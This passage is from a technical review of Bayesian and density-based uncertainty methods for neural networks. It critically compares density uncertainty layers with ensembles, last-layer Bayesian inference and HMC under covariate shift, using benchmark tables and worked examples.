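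It is also unclear how much density contributes to the improvement. Park and Blei don't report results with the layer's energy replaced by a constant, which would separate the effect of density from that of adding trainable noise. They varied the number of Gaussians in the energy model that needs less computation, from 1.25% to 20% of the layer's width. The log-likelihood score stayed between 0.118 and 0.124, with no improvement as the energy model became more flexible. Either a crude density estimate is enough for these images or the estimate doesn't matter much.

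These scores also come from images similar to the training data, so they don't test the density principle. A method can reduce calibration error without using density. Temperature scaling, for example, does this by dividing all the class scores by one number chosen on held-out data.

### Regression

The regression tests used nine datasets from the UCI repository, with 308 to 515,345 examples each. Park and Blei trained networks with two hidden layers on 20 random splits of each dataset, except Protein (five splits) and Year (one). They compared density uncertainty layers with rank-1 networks and the two kinds of dropout, but not with mean-field inference. Density uncertainty layers had the best log-likelihood and the lowest error on six of the nine datasets.

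The next table compares their negative log-likelihood with that of rank-1 networks, the strongest baseline on most of the datasets. The standard error treats the splits as independent. The last column is the score the layers' predictions would get if every prediction had a variance equal to the mean squared test error. That score is $\ln(\text{RMSE})+1.42$, where RMSE is the root mean squared error.

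| Dataset | Rank-1 | Density layers | Standard error of the difference | Layers' predictions with constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.588 | 2.523 | 0.07 | 2.50 |
| Concrete | 3.112 | 3.093 | 0.03 | 3.08 |
| Energy | 2.044 | 2.034 | 0.03 | 1.94 |
| Kin8nm | −1.194 | −1.234 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Naval | −4.956 | −5.274 | 0.01 | −6.2 to −5.1 |
| Protein | 2.771 | 2.821 | 0.004 | 2.82 |
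| Wine | 0.954 | 0.981 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Yacht | 2.712 | 2.593 | 0.02 | 2.34 |
| Year | 3.566 | 3.570 | – | 3.58 |

(Naval has a range because the published error, 0.001, has only one significant digit.)

Three of the six wins are smaller than their standard error. The wins on Kin8nm, Naval and Yacht are clear, and so is the loss on Protein. A split-by-split comparison could be more precise, but it can't be done from the published averages. Park and Blei warn that results on the smaller datasets vary a lot and can be sensitive to the settings.

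The last column shows that a constant variance would have given the layers about the same score or a better one on almost every dataset. This variance has an advantage because it uses the test errors, but it is only one number per dataset. The layers' gains on these datasets therefore seem to come from more accurate predictions, not from variance that changes usefully between inputs.

Random splits are also a poor test of the principle. Foong and colleagues' gap splits, which withhold the middle third of one input variable, would have been a better test.

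### Detecting house numbers

Park and Blei also tested OOD detection with the ResNet-14 networks, using photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. After training on CIFAR-10, the layers had an AUROC of 0.893, against 0.880 for the best baseline, but the layers' AUROC varied by 0.056 between seeds. After training on CIFAR-100, the advantage was much larger, at 0.800 against 0.681.

However, the baselines used the probability of the predicted class as their score, while the layers used the energy of the last convolutional layer's input. Anyone can fit a Gaussian to the features of an ordinary network and compute an energy from it. To find out whether the layers themselves helped, Park and Blei would have had to compare both methods using the same score, either energy or predicted probability.

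The energy score also flags inputs with unusually low energy, to which the variance rule assigns low variance. If familiar inputs have an average energy of 50, inputs with energies of 10 and 90 both score 1,600. But when $\beta$ is small, the layer gives the input with energy 90 nine times as much variance as the one with energy 10. Park and Blei don't say whether the house numbers had unusually high or low energy. If it was low, the layer added less noise to them than to ordinary photographs, so the variance would have been misleading even though the detector worked.

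### Missing baselines and outside tests

Park and Blei's comparisons leave out deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo sampling of the posterior. Deep ensembles are the most important omission. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), they generally did better than ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks when the ensembles had many members. Drawing more samples from the Bayesian ensembles didn't close the gap, because their performance had levelled off by 200 samples. Extra runs help less when each one already samples the posterior closely. In an example from *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), combining ten HMC runs hardly improved on a single run.

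Independent evidence on density uncertainty layers is scarce. Slavutsky and Blei tested them on a synthetic problem and found the wrong pattern of variance, but Blei also co-wrote the paper that proposed the layers. The Lightning UQ Box library implements the layers, but its documentation gives no benchmark for them. The benchmark that accompanied the library's release (Lehmann, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Lightning UQ Box*) leaves them out and compares 15 other methods at estimating storm wind speeds from satellite images. One test discarded predictions whose uncertainty exceeded the 80th percentile on validation images and measured how much the error fell.

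| Method | Typhoons: error | Fall after discarding | Calibration error | Cyclones: error | Fall after discarding | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 9.10 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 9.69 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.77 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 10.23 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Laplace | 9.64 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 10.53 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Mean-field | 9.15 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 11.82 | 1.56 | 0.23 |
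| DUE | 9.46 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.21 | 0.08 |

DUE, which applies a Gaussian process to learned features, was among the best calibrated methods on the typhoon dataset, but discarding its least certain predictions made the average error slightly worse on both datasets. This is probably because its Gaussian process assumes the same noise everywhere, so it can rank predictions only by how unusual their features are, and most large errors had other causes. A method can therefore be well calibrated on familiar data even if its uncertainty doesn't help find errors. The performance of Laplace and mean-field inference also varied greatly between the two datasets, so one new benchmark wouldn't settle how the density layers compare.

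### A Bayesian last layer

Much simpler methods can also produce uncertainty that rises away from the data. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) treat a trained network as linear in its weights, as the linearised Laplace approximation does. They apply Bayesian inference to this linear model, either for all the weights or only for those of the last layer. With only the last layer, the output is a weighted sum of the network's final hidden features, which form a vector $\phi(x)$.

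The last-layer version has a direct link to the density criterion. If $\Phi$ contains the training inputs' features, $\tau$ is the noise variance and the prior variance of each weight is $1/\lambda$, the epistemic variance is

$$\tau\,\phi(x)^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda\tau I\big)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

By Park and Blei's argument for linear regression, this is proportional to the energy of a zero-mean Gaussian fitted to the features. A Bayesian last layer therefore satisfies the criterion on its features without a new kind of layer. It also sets the scale of the uncertainty, which the criterion leaves open. That scale shrinks as data accumulate.

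In their experiments, Wilson and colleagues let $\tau$ go to zero, so the variance measures only the part of $\phi(x)$ that no combination of training features can reproduce. To sample from this posterior, they start the linear model at random weights and train it to match either the training outcomes (for regression) or the original network's outputs (for classification). Training removes the randomness in directions that affect the fit and leaves it elsewhere. Repeating this gives a set of linear models, and their disagreement is the uncertainty.

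Wilson and colleagues tested the common assumption that restricting inference to the last layer makes the uncertainty worse. They used marginal likelihood to compare last-layer inference with inference over all layers, in randomly initialised networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. Last-layer inference was worse only when there were far more examples than hidden units, and in their experiments this disadvantage disappeared after training.

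They also tested both versions on nine real regression datasets. The last-layer version had the better average log-likelihood on seven, though many of the differences were small compared with the spread. The next table gives results for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with the other dataset as the unfamiliar one. AUROC measures how well the variance of the predicted class's probability separates unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones.

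| Method | AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, trained on CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Memory, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.896 | 0.838 | 34 seconds | 10.5 GB |
| All weights | 0.896 | 0.792 | 7.6 minutes | 22.0 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.887 | 0.820 | 1.1 minutes | 11.4 GB |
| Deep ensemble | 0.909 | 0.797 | 47.8 hours | 14.2 GB |

Only the ensemble's time appears to include training whole networks. The methods' ranking by AUROC depends partly on which uncertainty score is used. With mutual information instead of variance, the ensemble had the highest AUROC of these four methods on both datasets, at 0.919 and 0.891, and the last-layer version reached 0.900 and 0.878. On GPT-2, a small language model that Wilson and colleagues adapted to classify film reviews, the last-layer version took a tenth of the time of the full version and was about as good at identifying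 wrong predictions.

Two further tests concern distance from the data. The first uses 20 training points from nearly the same cubic curve as Park and Blei's toy example. (The published training intervals, $[-4,2]$ and $[2,4]$, leave no gap, presumably because of a missing minus sign.) Both versions gave error bands that widened away from the points. In the second test, a small network learned to classify three separate clusters in the plane. Wilson and colleagues mapped the variance of several methods and judged that it rose with distance from the clusters for both of their versions and for SNGP, which needs a special architecture. A dataset with two crescent-shaped classes gave similar results.

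These tests are better evidence about the shape of the uncertainty than about its size. In the cubic example, Wilson and colleagues rescaled the variance afterwards to suit the problem. For the maps, they chose the prior scale to make the effect visible. That choice can't have created the pattern in the raw class scores, because they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, but it does affect the maps of probabilities. A Bayesian last layer is also vulnerable to feature collapse, like other methods that rely on learned features.

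### Accurate sampling under shifted inputs

A more accurate approximation of the posterior can make predictions worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared Bayesian networks sampled by HMC with ordinary training, which finds a single peak of the posterior. They were trying to explain an earlier result, in which a Bayesian ResNet-20 was over five points more accurate than the ordinary network on clean CIFAR-10 images but 25 points less accurate on heavily pixelated ones (44% against 69%).

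Their explanation begins with handwritten digits, where some pixels near the border are black in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. Ordinary training sets the weight to zero, the most probable value under the prior. Posterior samples give it random values, which harm predictions only when noise in a test image makes the pixel active.

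Suppose 100 of these pixels each take the value 1, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Together, the pixels add a random amount with standard deviation $0.2\times\sqrt{100}=2$ to a hidden unit's input. If that input would otherwise be $-1$, a ReLU unit should output 0, but its average output over the posterior samples is about 0.4.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation,

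$$\sum_j c_j x^j=c_0 ,$$

where $x^j$ is the $j$-th component of the input. The data then say nothing about one combination of first-layer weights and biases, which keeps its prior distribution. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions average to zero, so they widen the error bars without changing the mean prediction. In a deep network they pass through activation functions, and the mean prediction changes too.

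The experiments are consistent with this account. Posterior samples of the weights followed the prior almost exactly in directions where the training images hardly vary, and adding noise in those directions worsened the performance of the Bayesian networks but not the ordinary ones. The Bayesian networks were most competitive when digits were rotated or shifted, which tends to preserve linear relations. With fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

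Several cruder approximations avoid the problem. A deep ensemble averages solutions that each set the weights that the data don't constrain near zero, and dropout modifies the same kind of training. Mean-field inference also performs well on shifted inputs, although it is known to fail between clusters of training inputs.

This result is awkward for the density principle because the accurately sampled network conforms to it. The network's uncertainty rises when an input leaves the region of the training data, and its accuracy falls as a result. Whether this is a fault depends on the network's purpose. A classifier should ignore the noise in a noisy picture of a 7, since the picture still shows a 7, but the warning may be useful in a system that passes strange inputs to a person.

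Density uncertainty layers could have the same weakness, because they add noise before the activation function, and more of it at high energy. Suppose a layer has 50 units and a typical energy of 25, and one unit, uncorrelated with the rest, has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training. Moving that unit by 1 adds 5,000 to the energy, which raises the standard deviation of the density-dependent noise to about 14 times its usual value. Park and Blei did not test corrupted images, so we can't tell from their results how much this would reduce accuracy.

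### Reversing the rule in the prior

Izmailov and colleagues propose a remedy that runs almost exactly opposite to the density criterion. They give the first-layer weights the prior

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;a\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights therefore have little prior variance in directions where the inputs hardly vary. To satisfy the density criterion with a Gaussian energy, the weights would need a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is largest in those directions.

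Linear regression shows the effect on the posterior. The values below are the epistemic variance one unit from the centre of the data, with 1,000 examples, noise variance 1, $a=1$ and negligible $\epsilon$.

| Variance of the training inputs in that direction | Ordinary prior with variance 1 | Covariance prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 1 | close to 0 |

Under the ordinary prior, the variance keeps rising as a direction becomes less common in the training data. Under the covariance prior, it rises at first but is almost zero in a direction absent from the data. Using the covariance prior therefore means assuming that such directions don't matter. This is correct for noise on a digit's border, but not for a new kind of object that differs from the training data only in those directions. This is an example of the trade-off between good predictions and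 high OOD uncertainty that D'Angelo and Henning suspected.

The prior improved accuracy under most of the shifts tested and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, especially on new datasets. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one, and on digits, a convolutional network needed a second special prior to improve much.

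Later work has pursued robustness in other ways. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) accepts the explanation and stresses that performance on clean and corrupted inputs depends heavily on the combination of prior and likelihood. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022), Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues keep the weights fixed and multiply each hidden unit by a random variable. They interpret this noise as a way of training on many simulated corruptions, and they found that encouraging more varied noise improved uncertainty on corrupted images. Like density uncertainty layers, their networks use fixed weights and random noise, but the noise is not tied to density. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) approximates the posterior after ordinary training. Its log-likelihood was competitive on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and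 worse beyond that, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was competitive for only some corruptions.

### Costs and guarantees compared

The methods also differ in how much computation they need for training and for prediction. Density uncertainty layers require a new training run with an energy model in every layer, and each prediction takes many passes through the network (25 in Park and Blei's image tests). Park and Blei count the extra operations but give no training times. A five-member ensemble needs five training runs but only five passes per prediction. A Bayesian last layer can reuse an existing network, and because all its samples share the same features, a prediction takes one pass plus a few small matrix products. HMC needs far more computation than any of these. Izmailov and colleagues' experiments took several hours on eight powerful processors even for small networks.

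| Method | Guarantee | Extra cost | Accuracy | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density uncertainty layers | New noise in each layer follows a fitted energy, but the bound for the whole network is very weak | New training run, energy models, many passes per prediction | Equal to or above the baselines in Park and Blei's image tests | Variance rises in the toy gap, with no results for corrupted images |
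| Mean-field inference | Closest member of a simple family to a stated posterior, if the optimiser finds it | More parameters, many passes | Weak on WRN-28, mixed on storms | Can lose uncertainty between clusters but copes well with corruption |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Little, because its family of distributions is so narrow | Many passes | Close to ordinary training | Can lose uncertainty between clusters but copes well with corruption |
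| Deep ensemble | None for the variance | One training run per member | Usually among the best | Strong under corruption |
| Bayesian last layer | Exact inference for a linear model, given fixed features | Seconds to hours after training | Close to that of the trained network | Variance rises as features leave the range of the training features, but not if they collapse |
| HMC | Approaches the stated posterior in a long enough run | Very high | Better than ordinary training on familiar images | Follows the prior, and accuracy can fall sharply under noise |
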